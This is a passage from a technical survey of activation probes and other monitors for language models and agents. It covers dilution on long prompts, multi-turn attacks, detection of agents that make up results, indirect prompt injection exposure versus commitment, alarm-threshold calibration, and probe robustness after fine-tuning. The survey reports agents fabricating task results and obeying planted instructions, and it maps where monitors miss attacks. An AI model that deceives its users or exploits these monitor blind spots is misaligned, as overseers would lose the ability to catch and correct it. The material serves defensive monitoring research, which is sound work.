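| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% | 14% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 55% | 0.2% | 27% | 15% |

The mean probe missed 14% of short attacks and the attention probe missed 10%, so a builder who tested only on short inputs would have had no reason to expect either to fail on long ones. On long inputs, the paper's results show that the attention probe raised no false alarms and missed 88% of attacks, as expected from dilution. The paper's text instead describes it as raising too many alarms on these inputs.

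The maximum probes erred in the other direction, by flagging harmless long prompts. One with 10 heads flagged 7.8% of them, while one with 20 heads flagged 82%. The way the researchers chose the probes may partly explain this. They trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one with the lowest error on short validation data, which could not show which versions would flag harmless long text. They also found that maximum probes varied unusually widely from one starting point to another.

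The researchers selected the rolling-window probe for further work. It had lower overall error than the older probe types in at least 99.6% of resampled comparisons, but it was not statistically distinguishable from the other leading designs, including one found by an automated search. The miss rates on long inputs match whole numbers out of 231 attacks, a smaller sample than the size of the project suggests. With that sample, the selected probe's 3.0% miss rate would be seven misses, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.5% to 6%. This is good evidence against the mean probe but weak evidence that the selected probe misses fewer long attacks than prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash does.

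Training on long inputs also works. The attention probe that missed 88% of long attacks missed 1.3% after the researchers added long examples to its training data, and its overall error was slightly lower than the selected probe's (2.4% against 2.6%). But training cost 22 times as much. The activations from a single layer for a million-token prompt take up about 8 gigabytes, at 4,096 numbers per activation and two bytes per number. A training set of such prompts doesn't fit in the memory of the chips that train the probe, so the researchers had to build a system that moved activations in and out of memory during training. The 22-fold figure covers only training the probe, not the other costs of keeping a monitor up to date.

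A builder's choice of pooling rule depends heavily on whether they test for length. In a separate comparison, Kramár and colleagues used public text-classification datasets and activations from the open model Gemma 2 9B, training and testing on the same kind of text. The attention probe did as well as any other design, with a median AUROC of about 0.98. A builder relying on that test would have chosen the attention probe, which fails on long prompts.

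Evidence from ordinary model output covers much shorter lengths. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) tests probes that detect hallucination, meaning false statements in a model's answers. Taking the maximum score beat taking the mean in all six conditions. On the model Mistral-Nemo, the gap grew from 8.1 points of AUROC with a 256-token limit to 12.1 points with a 1,024-token limit. That fits the dilution account, although the two settings also differed in their prompts and proportions of false answers. At about a thousand tokens, stray high scores are evidently still rare enough for the maximum to outperform the mean.

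### Conversations with several turns

The results on conversations are worse, and pooling explains less of them. In the synthetic test conversations, attacks began harmlessly and became malicious over several turns, while harmless conversations discussed security throughout. The selected probe missed 26% of the attacks, nearly nine times its miss rate on padded prompts. The exponential average missed only 5% but flagged three-quarters of the harmless conversations.

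The intent in these conversations builds up gradually, so there may be no short run of tokens that looks harmful alone, whereas a padded prompt states the whole request in one passage. Activations draw on earlier turns, so a ten-token window can in principle reflect the whole exchange. But a probe needs examples of that pattern to learn it, and this training set had 41. A probe trained with long single prompts added to its data still missed 29% of harmful conversations. Even the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reads the text rather than the activations, missed 14% and flagged 20% of harmless conversations.

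The harmless set is too small for fine comparisons. Its false-positive rates correspond to whole numbers of conversations out of 61, so the selected probe's 11% and the long-trained probe's 4.9% differ by only four conversations.

### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

A cascade uses the probe for clear cases and a language model for the rest. It has two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

- score at or below τ₁: treat the input as harmless
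- score between τ₁ and τ₂: ask the language model
- score at or above τ₂: raise the alarm

To choose the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start from a system that sends every input to the language model. They then let the probe classify the lowest- and highest-scoring inputs instead, at each step choosing those that add the least error per language-model call avoided. Sometimes this reduces the error, because the probe is right on inputs that the language model gets wrong.

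The selected probe combined with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. At the setting with the lowest error, the probe sent 8% of inputs to Flash according to the main text, but about 3% according to an appendix. The error bars are wide and overlap for most settings. Flash was a better second stage than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every cost level. Anthropic's production system has a similar two-stage design, but every alarm in that system also depends on the second classifier.

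The reported cascade results combine all the test sets, so they don't show how much the language model helps on long inputs. It may not help much, because it receives only the cases where the probe's score is uncertain, and a diluted attack scores almost the same as harmless text. In the worked example, any band of scores that includes an attack at −0.99 would also send most harmless prompts to the language model. The language model can also fail on long inputs, as Flash Lite did when it missed 55% of the long attacks, so both stages need their own long-input test.

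Kramár and colleagues list other limits. They monitored only user inputs, not the model's responses, and did not study whether a probe could flag a response partway through. They tested one kind of misuse in depth and did not try probes that read all layers. They report that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the monitor.

### From padded prompts to agent runs

Padded prompts test whether a monitor can find one request in a large amount of code. In an agent session, the model acts at many points, and the evidence may be in a tool's output, the agent's report or a contradiction between them. The selected probe's 3% miss rate therefore can't be assumed to apply to agents, however long the padded prompts were.

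In studies of agents, monitors often read only some of the tokens to avoid dilution. Zhang and colleagues scored only the agent's text in sessions that averaged 16 turns, then took the highest token score. Their false-claim probe still had the low recall reported earlier. Other monitors read a single token or a short stretch of tokens before each action. A long session then requires many checks, and each can be wrong. In an example from *Doomed from the Start* (2026), two checks that each pass 98% of successful sessions may together pass only 96%.

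### Moving to different tools

An agent may use tools that were not in its monitor's training data. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, tested this case on GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. They trained probes on steps from NVIDIA's Nemotron function-calling dataset, then applied them without adjustment to multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which has different tools and a different format.

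One probe predicts whether the next step needs a tool. Another classifies the next tool call as low risk (such as looking something up), medium risk (such as writing a file) or high risk (such as sending a message or running a command). Both average activations over the last 32 tokens before the action, so a long session can't dilute the score. The main versions take their input from sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express an activation as a small number of active features. These features make it easier for an auditor to see what set off a warning.

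The paper reports the share of steps each probe labeled correctly. The table also shows the score for always choosing the most common label, calculated from the paper's counts and error rates.

| Probe | Nemotron | Commonest answer | BFCL | Commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool need, GPT-OSS | 75% | 52% | 88% | about 88% |
| Tool need, Gemma | 71% | 51% | 78% | about 88% |
| Tool risk, GPT-OSS | 90% | 89% | 47% | not reported |
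| Tool risk, Gemma | 89% | 87% | 44% | not reported |

The agreement figures don't establish Tatsat and Shater's conclusion that the tool-need signal transfers well. The agents' own error rates imply that about 88% of the BFCL steps needed a tool, so a rule that always answered "tool needed" would match the GPT-OSS probe's agreement and exceed the Gemma probe's. The probes may still rank steps correctly, but showing that would require an AUROC or separate error rates for steps that needed a tool and steps that didn't.

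The drop in the tool-risk scores is real but hard to interpret. On Nemotron, the probes barely beat calling every action low-risk. Probes on the raw activations did clearly better there, scoring 94% for GPT-OSS and 96% for Gemma, but their scores also fell on BFCL, to about 52% and 53%. Some of the loss may come from the labels, since the researchers defined risk by keywords in Nemotron's tools and then mapped BFCL's tools onto the same three levels by rule of thumb. In one stock-trading episode that they print in full, the GPT-OSS probe rated all five steps high-risk, including looking up an order and reading account information. Only the first step, which placed the order, had a high-risk label.

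### Early and late in a session

A monitor can also lose accuracy when it moves between stages of the same session. In *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Qwen3-14B tasks they could not properly complete, for example because a download tool was missing. Some agents admitted the failure, and others made up a result without being told to deceive. The researchers used 1,500 sessions for training and 500 for testing. Half of the sessions were deceptive, and each had at most 30 turns.

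For each session, the detector used only activations from before the first step marked as revealing whether the agent would be honest. These activations were averaged over tokens and then over steps, at every layer. The detector is more complex than a linear probe. It learns a similarity measure and checks whether a new session is closer to stored honest sessions or stored deceptive ones.

Eight detectors were trained on the steps before the revealing one. One used all of those steps, and the other seven left out the last one, two, and so on up to seven. Each detector had an AUROC between 0.849 and 0.904 when the test data left out the same number of steps as its training data, and between 0.782 and 0.914 when the number differed. The lowest score came from the detector trained without the last three steps and tested with all of them included.

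This is encouraging, but the stages overlap heavily. If a session has ten steps before the revealing one, one stage averages over all ten and the next averages over the first nine, so much of the test reuses the same steps. Short sessions also have no steps left once seven are removed, so the later figures may describe a different mix of tasks.

Li and colleagues found a larger shift when they counted from the start of the session. The unchanged detectors had a mean AUROC of 0.512, barely above chance, when given only the first step, and 0.800 after ten steps. Probably little had gone wrong by the first step, in which case no monitor could have done much better. Even so, a single figure for whole sessions would hide the weak start, and a developer who hoped to stop deceptive runs early would be relying on the monitor at the steps where it works worst. The study tested only one model, and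 deceptive sessions are unlikely to make up half of real sessions, as they did in the test.

### Seeing a malicious instruction and obeying it

Agents read emails, web pages and files that strangers can write. An attacker can plant an instruction in them, such as an order to forward private messages. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. A monitor might detect that the agent has read such an instruction (exposure) or that it is about to obey it (commitment). The two often occur together in test data, so a builder can mistake a probe that is very good at detecting one for a probe that detects the other.

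Exposure to planted instructions is comparatively easy to detect. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran eight open models on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated workplaces in which attackers plant instructions. They planned 61,608 sessions for each fully covered model, with a limit of 32,000 tokens. A linear probe read one activation per turn, just before the model began to respond. They labelled a turn positive if the latest tool result contained a planted instruction, whatever the agent did next.

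The researchers trained on 8 combinations of workplace, attack and system prompt, then tested on 16 in which all three were new. AUROC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979 across the models. They picked each model's layer by its score on that same test, so these figures are slightly optimistic. A probe for Qwen3-8B also reached 0.965 on sessions from two other benchmarks. On transcripts from other models, it did about as well as the probes built for those models. This fits the earlier pattern for targets visible in the text.

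With few training examples, the probe's AUROC rose quickly on its training data but lagged on new combinations, which suggests that it had learned details specific to the training set. More training data narrowed the gap, and AUROC on the new combinations reached 0.909 with 256 examples.

Commitment to a planted instruction is much harder to detect than exposure to one. In *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, Sinha (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generate the next tool call in 280 AgentDojo cases. The model obeyed a planted instruction in 141 cases and saw one but did not obey it in 99. The other 40 cases had no planted instruction. Sinha first trained a probe in the obvious way, to separate the 141 unsafe cases from the rest.

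| Outcome | Cases | Flagged before the action |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed the instruction | 141 | 141 |
| Saw it but did not obey | 99 | 99 |
| No planted instruction | 40 | 18 |

The probe flagged every unsafe action in advance, but it also flagged every case in which the agent read the instruction and still behaved well. It perfectly separated cases in which the agent had read the instruction from clean cases (AUROC 1.000), but it poorly predicted which of the agents that had read it would obey (AUROC 0.672).

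Sinha then trained probes only on exposed cases, to distinguish those where the model obeyed from those where it did not. The score for the same type of probe, which compares an activation with the average of each class, rose to 0.763. Logistic regression scored 0.853, or 0.795 when all cases from one user task stayed on the same side of the split. A classifier using only weighted word counts from the visible text scored 0.855 and 0.780 respectively, so the activations added little to what the text already showed. To catch 90% of the unsafe actions, the logistic probe had to flag 34% of the exposed cases in which the agent behaved well.

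Logistic regression had been the better probe, but its score fell from 0.853 to 0.572 on cases with differently worded attacks, while the class-average probe held at 0.756 and the word counts at 0.794. In a travel-booking setting, the three scored 0.684, 0.837 and 0.717 respectively. These tests had only 33 and 15 unsafe cases, so the ranking is uncertain, but logistic regression's fall to 0.572 is too large to attribute to chance.

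Commitment was also partly predictable in two other models of about 7 billion parameters, where probes trained on exposed cases reached AUROCs of 0.896 and 0.912. Training on a mixed set, the obvious method, produced a probe that picked up both exposure and commitment on one model but ranked exposed cases below clean ones on the other. A builder therefore can't assume that a mixed training set will teach a probe to detect commitment rather than exposure.

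These cases are less realistic than the ones from Dong and colleagues. The model chose its own action, but each case had just three steps and no live environment responded to it.

Exposure to planted instructions may still be the right thing to detect, depending on what the alarm does. Dong and colleagues used their probe to decide when to start the model's reasoning with a short warning about planted instructions. On difficult AgentDojo settings, this cut the attack success rate from 34.6% to zero for Qwen3.5-27B. An unneeded warning does little harm. If the alarm ended the session instead, it would also stop agents that had read an email containing planted instructions and correctly ignored them.

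### Putting together a test set

A simple way to test for dilution is to insert the same short positive examples into harmless texts of, say, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 tokens, and plot recall against length. Results should also be reported separately for each insertion position. Kramár and colleagues placed requests in three positions but report one combined miss rate, which could hide a weakness in one position. Measuring false alarms requires scoring harmless texts of the same lengths with nothing inserted.

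The builder should test the monitor on recorded sessions from the agent it will watch, because padded prompts can't replace them. These should include harmless sessions that look alarming, such as those in which the agent read a planted instruction and ignored it, or a tool failed and the agent admitted it. The builder should keep all variants of a task on the same side of the train-test split and, if possible, hold out whole sets of tools from training. Scoring each session after its first few steps, halfway through and at the end shows how early the monitor becomes useful.

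Testing on long harmless sessions takes the most resources, because each session counts as only one sample however many tokens it contains. If a monitor raises no alarms in 300 independent sessions, the builder can be 95% confident that it flags fewer than about 1% of such sessions. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 sessions without an alarm.

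## Setting an alarm threshold that holds in use

To turn a monitor's scores into alarms, an operator has to pick a single threshold, which requires a limit on false alarms and a unit for counting them, such as a message, a task or a session. If an agent service handles 10,000 harmless tasks a day and its staff can review 50 false alarms, the limit is 0.5% of harmless tasks. The monitor's performance at thresholds that exceed this limit is irrelevant to the operator, but it still affects the AUROC.

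Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested detectors that read a model's internals against twelve families of jailbreak, on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The linear probes had mean AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.95, but caught on average only 19% to 42% of attacks when thresholds were set for a 1% false-positive rate on real users' prompts.

A small change in the threshold can also change recall sharply. One of the detectors, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of stored harmless and malicious prompts. On Llama-2, its AUROC on one family of attacks was 0.942, but it caught 11% of them at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. Recall rose this quickly because most of these attacks had very similar scores.

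A probe can become more useful even when its AUROC falls. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, trained a probe to predict whether a model would refuse a request, then trained a second version optimized only for false-positive rates up to 10%. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting recall rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt for the 5% setting cut recall from 72% to 57%, so the method isn't reliable.

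### Counting alarms by task

False alarms add up over the steps of a task as they do over the tokens of a long prompt. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags a share p of harmless steps, so that each passes with probability 1 − p. If the steps are independent, all n steps of a task pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one false alarm during the task is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 5%, this grows quickly:

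| Steps in the task | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless tasks with a false alarm | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |

An operator who reads "5% false positives" in a test report and expects to review one harmless task in 20 may therefore have to review two in five.

Like tokens, real steps are not independent, and a monitor that wrongly flags one will often flag the next. If the same 5% of tasks set off the alarm at every step, the false alarm rate per task stays at 5%. If no task has more than one false alarm, the step-level rates add up to np, which is 50% for ten steps. For ten-step tasks, a step-level rate of 5% is therefore compatible with any task-level rate from 5% to 50%. Collecting more steps does not narrow that range unless the operator records which steps belong to the same task.

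One safe way to set the per-step alarm rate is to divide the per-task limit by the number of steps. In a ten-step task, a rate of 0.5% per step guarantees at most a 5% chance of any alarm, whether or not alarms cluster. But this is stricter than necessary when alarms cluster, and it requires knowing in advance how many steps the longest task will have.

It is better to set the threshold using only the highest score each harmless task reaches at any step. A task sets off the alarm exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold, so this accounts for both clustering and varying length. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) uses this procedure for agents. Its scores come from separate verifier models, but the procedure works for any score, including a probe's.

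Researchers disagree about whether to transform the scores before applying a threshold. Sadhuka and colleagues estimate at each step how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failing run than in a successful one, and report catching more failures this way than by thresholding the raw score. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on maths solutions and harmful conversations. A single threshold on the raw score was competitive and raised alarms earlier, although the more complex method caught more cases in some tests. An earlier alarm may matter more than catching more cases if the monitor is meant to interrupt a run.

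### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

If a threshold is aimed exactly at a 5% false-positive limit, its true false-positive rate will exceed the limit about half the time, even when the threshold is set from a large sample. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 datasets, each with about 500 harmless cases, and set each threshold at the score that 5% of those cases exceeded. Only about half of the thresholds had a true false-positive rate below 5%.

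To be confident of staying within the limit, the operator has to set the threshold higher. The highest threshold that the sample can justify is its top score, with an alarm only for cases that exceed it. Let α be the limit, and call the score that a share α of all harmless cases exceed the cut-off. The threshold is too low only if every case in the sample scored below the cut-off. Each does so with probability 1 − α, so for n independent cases the chance is (1 − α)ⁿ. Keeping that chance to at most δ requires

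n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

For 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) and a 5% limit, the formula gives 58.4, so the operator needs 59 cases. With a 10% limit, it gives 28.4, so 29 are enough. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out that if the top score in the sample cannot meet the requirement, no lower score can.

Schirmer and colleagues also describe a rule that needs fewer cases, at least 1/α − 1, but gives a weaker guarantee. It keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit on average over possible samples, though the threshold set from any one sample may give a rate above the limit.

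| Limit on false alarms | Cases for 95% confidence | Cases for control on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 9 |
| 5% | 59 | 19 |
| 1% | 299 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 999 |

These minimums are just enough to set a threshold, and the resulting threshold is stricter than it needs to be. With 59 cases, a threshold at the top score has an expected false-positive rate of 1 in 60, or 1.7%, so the operator gives up recall to be sure of staying under 5%. Larger samples reduce this loss. In Gao's experiments, the threshold for a 5% limit could be set at the second-highest score with 100 cases (expected rate 2.0%) and at the twelfth-highest with 372 (3.2%).

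The cases must be independent of one another and of the probe's training data, so ten attempts at one task count as one case. Agent datasets can therefore contain far fewer independent cases than attempts.

### What happened on agent benchmarks

Gao applied this procedure to planted instructions in AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated workplaces. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Just after the agent read a tool result containing a planted instruction, each monitor predicted whether the agent would follow the instruction.

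The agent attempted every case ten times, with some randomness in its choices. A case's harmless score was the highest among attempts where the agent did not carry out the instruction, and its positive score was the highest among attempts where the agent did. Of the 82 test cases that reached the monitoring point, 75 had a harmless score and 38 had a positive one. Thirty-one had both scores and counted in both groups.

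The thresholds came from 100 harmless cases with different user tasks. One monitor used only visible information, including word statistics and a larger Qwen model's predictions. Two used activations, one at the last token and the other averaged over the whole request. A fourth combined the visible information with the last-token activations.

| Monitor | AUROC | False alarms, 5% setting | Caught, 5% setting | False alarms, 10% setting | Caught, 10% setting |
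|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible information | 0.786 | 2 of 75 | 2 of 38 | 15 of 75 | 22 of 38 |
| Last-token activation | 0.803 | 0 of 75 | 2 of 38 | 14 of 75 | 20 of 38 |
| Combined | 0.799 | 0 of 75 | 1 of 38 | 15 of 75 | 22 of 38 |
| Average activation | 0.922 | 0 of 75 | 0 of 38 | 0 of 75 | 4 of 38 |

The monitor with the best AUROC (0.922) caught none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% setting. This comparison is slightly unfair because that AUROC measures how well the monitor ranked single attempts, while the other AUROCs and all the counts are for whole cases. Zero out of 38 is also compatible with a true recall of up to about 9%. Even so, no operator could rely on any of these monitors at that setting.

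At the 10% setting, the other three monitors raised false alarms on 18.7% to 20.0% of harmless cases, about twice the limit. Gao calculated that if the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms in 75 would have been 0.17%. More likely, harmless cases tended to score higher in the test tasks than in the calibration tasks, even though both came from one benchmark. The certificate depends on the two sets being alike, and a larger calibration sample would not have removed the difference between them.

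These figures depend partly on the ten-attempt design, which suits a system that may retry a task, whereas most agents run a task once. The design also scores all ten attempts afterwards, so it doesn't represent a monitor that stops the agent at the first alarm and prevents later attempts. Gao later recalculated the results for fewer attempts, setting new thresholds each time. With one, three or five attempts, the combined monitor's false-alarm rate at the 10% setting was 11% to 12%, so the large overrun appeared only with ten. Its recall at the 5% setting was poor throughout, between 0% and 14%.

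Using single attempts would not have given a clear answer either, because the combined monitor's recall at the 10% setting ranged from 0% to 96% across the ten possible choices of attempt. The study also had only 38 positive cases, below its preset minimum of 40, and covered one agent model and one type of attack.

The second agent test, on ST-WebAgentBench, ended before it could measure recall. The monitors predicted whether a browser agent would fail at tasks in SuiteCRM, a program for managing customer records. The activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.874, and the test set alone contained 2,237 scored steps. But because many sessions were variants of the same task, the calibration set had only 23 independent harmless cases, fewer than the 29 needed to limit the false-positive rate to 10% or the 59 needed for 5%. The procedure therefore set the threshold to infinity, so the monitors never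 raised an alarm. Their false-positive rate of zero would be misleading if reported alone.

The 10% threshold narrowly missed the requirement. With 23 cases, setting the threshold at the highest score keeps the false alarm rate under 10% with 91% confidence. The rule that controls the false alarm rate only on average would have allowed thresholds at both limits. An operator might reasonably accept a weaker guarantee for an alarm that only prompts a person to look, as long as the report states which guarantee applies.

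Certified thresholds can work on agents when there is enough data. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) had 290 successful runs of an agent that operates a desktop computer. With the false alarm limit set at 10%, its threshold gave 6.6% false alarms and caught 42% of failures, typically 31 steps before the run ended. CURA reads screenshots, actions and the agent's written reasoning, not activations, so its results support the calibration method but not probes in particular. The certificate covers only false alarms, and the monitor missed more than half of the failures.

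A large sample does not help if too many cases share the top score. With a 10% limit on false alarms, 25 of the 48 monitor runs in *PrefixGuard* (2026) raised no alert on any test session. These monitors sort sessions into a limited number of risk states, and successful sessions reached the highest state so often that alerting on it would have exceeded the limit. On the τ²-Bench benchmark, the same method gave 8.8% false alarms and 84% recall. A probe could have a similar problem if its probabilities round to 1.0, so setting the threshold on the score before the sigmoid is safer.

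Gao also tested monitors on single prompts, and those that used activations stayed within both false-alarm limits. On the high-stakes data from McKenzie and colleagues, a monitor combining text and activations had 0.7% false alarms and 64% recall at the 5% setting, while a text-only monitor had 38% recall. At the same setting, the combined monitor predicted refusals with 2.4% false alarms and 72% recall. Some of the refusal requests had also appeared in the training data, but the combined monitor's recall was still 71% on the 762 that had not. The monitor without activations exceeded the 10% limit on the refusal task, with 11.8% false alarms.

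### Thresholds that fail on another dataset

A probe that still ranks cases fairly well on new data may need a new threshold, because a shift in scores can make the old one unsuitable without changing the AUROC.

Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, tested a probe for breaches of written rules on eleven datasets covering regulation and general safety. When they fitted it on ten datasets and scored the one left out, its mean AUROC was 0.728, compared with 0.849 for probes fitted on the dataset being scored. The threshold transferred far worse. A single threshold meant for 95% recall across all areas produced false-positive rates between 77% and 94%. They therefore reuse the probe but set a new threshold for each area.

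Moving from curated prompts to real users' prompts also raises the false alarm rate. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of harmless instructions, then applied them to harmless prompts from two collections of real conversations, ToxicChat and WildChat. The linear probes flagged 12% to 20% of the ToxicChat prompts and 15% to 26% of the WildChat prompts. Random variation in a sample of 200 could explain rates only up to about 9%. The probes had also trained on other Dolly prompts as harmless examples, which may have lowered Dolly's scores and therefore the thresholds. But most of the detectors that had not used Dolly this way also flagged more than 5%.

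Setting new thresholds on ToxicChat lowered the false-alarm rate on held-out prompts to roughly 3–5%. It also cut the linear probe's average recall from 95% to 71% on Llama-2 and from 77% to 40% on Vicuna. Much of the recall under the old threshold had depended on a false-alarm rate that the operator had not agreed to.

Recall can also drop sharply when a threshold is applied to a different set of prompts. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four models with XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests use the same alarming words. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19%, 22%, 22% and 34% of the toxic prompts in another set, OR-Bench.

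The threshold explains only part of that drop. The probes also ranked prompts less well on OR-Bench, with AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.84, compared with 0.88 to 0.93 on XSTest. The threshold may also have been too high because of how the probes were trained. For this test, Tsatsos fitted each probe on all 450 XSTest prompts. If the threshold came from those same prompts, training would have given the unsafe ones unusually high scores and so raised the threshold. The results fit this explanation, since the probes caught far more of the toxic prompts, 59% to 81%, at their default threshold of zero.

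The default threshold was not usable either. It flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but 29% to 42% of harmless OR-Bench prompts that sound dangerous. With the same probe and threshold, an operator whose users often ask about medicines or computer security would therefore get far more false alarms than one whose users ask for recipes.

### Setting and checking the threshold

The best source of calibration cases is recent traffic from the service where the monitor will run. The operator can run the monitor without acting on its alarms, record the highest score for each task, and have someone read the top-scoring tasks to remove any real misbehaviour. Only those tasks need careful labels, because a harmless task that scores far below the threshold does not affect where the threshold is set. Several sessions from one user, or several versions of one task, should count as one case.

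A single false-alarm limit for all traffic can hide large differences between groups. In Gao's AgentDojo test, the monitor that used visible information had a false-alarm rate of 2.7% overall at the 5% setting, but 14% on tasks in the messaging program Slack. The operator can set a separate threshold for each important group, but each group then needs its own 59 cases for a 5% limit, or 299 for a 1% limit.

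The operator should then measure the false-alarm rate on later traffic that was not used to set the threshold. With a 5% limit, 300 independent harmless tasks should produce at most about 15 false alarms on average. A count of 25 or more would occur only about 1% of the time if the true rate were 5%, so it is good evidence that the traffic has changed. A model update can shift scores in the same way even if the traffic hasn't changed.

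## Deciding which model updates call for a re-test

Developers often change a deployed model, for example by compressing it to save money, fine-tuning it for a customer or replacing it with a successor. Re-testing a monitor after each change means running labelled examples through the new version and measuring the frozen probe's AUROC and its recall and false-positive rate at the threshold in use. An operator with several monitors and frequent updates needs to know when this work is unnecessary.

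Two studies from 2026 measured how well frozen probes perform after model updates, and their main results seem to conflict. In one, fine-tuning caused large losses in nearly half of the cases, while in the other, probes lost almost no accuracy after much heavier retraining.

### Quantization against fine-tuning

The larger study, *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026), covers two open chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Duan fitted linear probes to the original models, then froze the probes and applied them to updated versions of the models. Each probe reads one activation, at the last token of the chat-formatted prompt.

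The first of the four monitors detects harmful requests, and the second detects personal data. The third, which Duan calls refusal-compliance, separates the safe and unsafe prompts in XSTest, so its labels describe the prompt and not whether the model refused. The fourth detects high-stakes situations, using synthetic examples built from paired templates. Each monitor had at most 1,000 examples, 70% of which were used for training.

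Five of the twelve updates were quantization methods. Six came from three LoRA runs, which trained the model on general instructions, on safety and refusals, and on rewriting text to remove personal data. Duan tested each LoRA twice, once with its matrices kept separate and once with them merged permanently into the weights. The twelfth update was a safety LoRA trained on a quantized model, a method called QLoRA.

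Duan repeated each combination of model, monitor and update at six layers, with five probes per layer, each fitted to a different 85% of the training examples. A cell is one combination of model, monitor, update, layer and probe. The full design would have 2 × 4 × 12 × 6 × 5 = 2,880 cells, but three of the quantized versions were available only for Qwen, which leaves 2,520. Every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.75 before the update. A big drop is a fall in AUROC of 0.05 or more, and a failure is an AUROC below 0.70 after the update.

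| Update | Cells | Median AUROC change | Big drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, 8-bit or 4-bit (INT8, NF4) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization, weights only (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization, weights and activations (W8A8) | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
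| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization caused big drops in 16 of 840 cells (1.9%) and no failures. With any cutoff for a big drop from 0.03 to 0.07, quantization as a whole causes big drops in less than 7% of cells, while each kind of fine-tuning causes them in more than 35%. Merging the LoRA made almost no difference to which cells had big drops.

### Which monitors lost the most

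The table shows results by monitor, with recall changes in percentage points.

| Monitor | Median AUROC before | Median AUROC change | Recall change at 1% false positives | Recall change at 5% | Big drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 | −13.8 | 57% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 | −8.7 | 36% |
| High-stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 | −6.9 | 21% |
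| Refusal (XSTest) | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 | −1.7 | 8% |

Quantization accounts for a third of these cells but only 16 of the 768 big drops, so the figures understate the effect of fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the personal-data monitor therefore had a big drop in at least 82% of cells and failed in 43%. The refusal monitor had a big drop in at most 12% and never failed.

Recall fell substantially even where AUROC changed little. The high-stakes monitor lost a median of 0.014 in AUROC but almost 12 points of recall at a false-positive rate of 1%. The recall figures are rough, because a test set with at most 150 harmless examples allows only one false alarm at that rate. They also assume a threshold that gives that rate on the updated model, so an operator who keeps the old threshold may do better or worse.

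Part of the ranking reflects how well each monitor worked to begin with. AUROC is compressed near 1, so a strong monitor can lose much of the separation between its two classes before AUROC falls by 0.05. Suppose the scores in each class follow a bell curve with the same spread, and let d′ be the distance between the two averages divided by that spread. Then

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If an update removed a fifth of d′ from every monitor, the refusal monitor would fall from 0.993 to 0.975, while the personal-data monitor would fall from 0.848 to 0.794 and count as a big drop. Applied to the medians in the table, the formula suggests that the personal-data monitor lost about 31% of its separation and the other three lost 8% to 12%. The personal-data monitor was therefore more fragile by either measure, but much of the difference among the other three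 comes from their starting points.

Duan suggests that detecting personal data depends on fine details of the text, which fine-tuning may displace more easily than a broad notion such as harmfulness. Duan also suggests that the privacy training added to the damage. It can't be the whole reason, because in the subset of cells later used for repair experiments, this monitor lost 0.13 to 0.15 after each of the three updates, and only one of them was privacy training.

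### How far the percentages can be trusted

The confidence intervals in Duan's paper are too narrow. The interval for big drops after LoRA, 40% to 47%, treats 720 cells as independent. But all 1,680 fine-tuned cells come from eight main training runs, four on each model. The merged versions reuse the LoRA runs, and the five probes for each layer were trained on overlapping samples of the same examples. The sample size is therefore closer to eight than to 1,680 for a developer who wants to know how often the next fine-tuning run will damage a probe.

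Duan trained three independent versions of the safety LoRA as a check. The median AUROC change varied by up to 0.024 between them, about two-thirds of the typical loss of 0.037.

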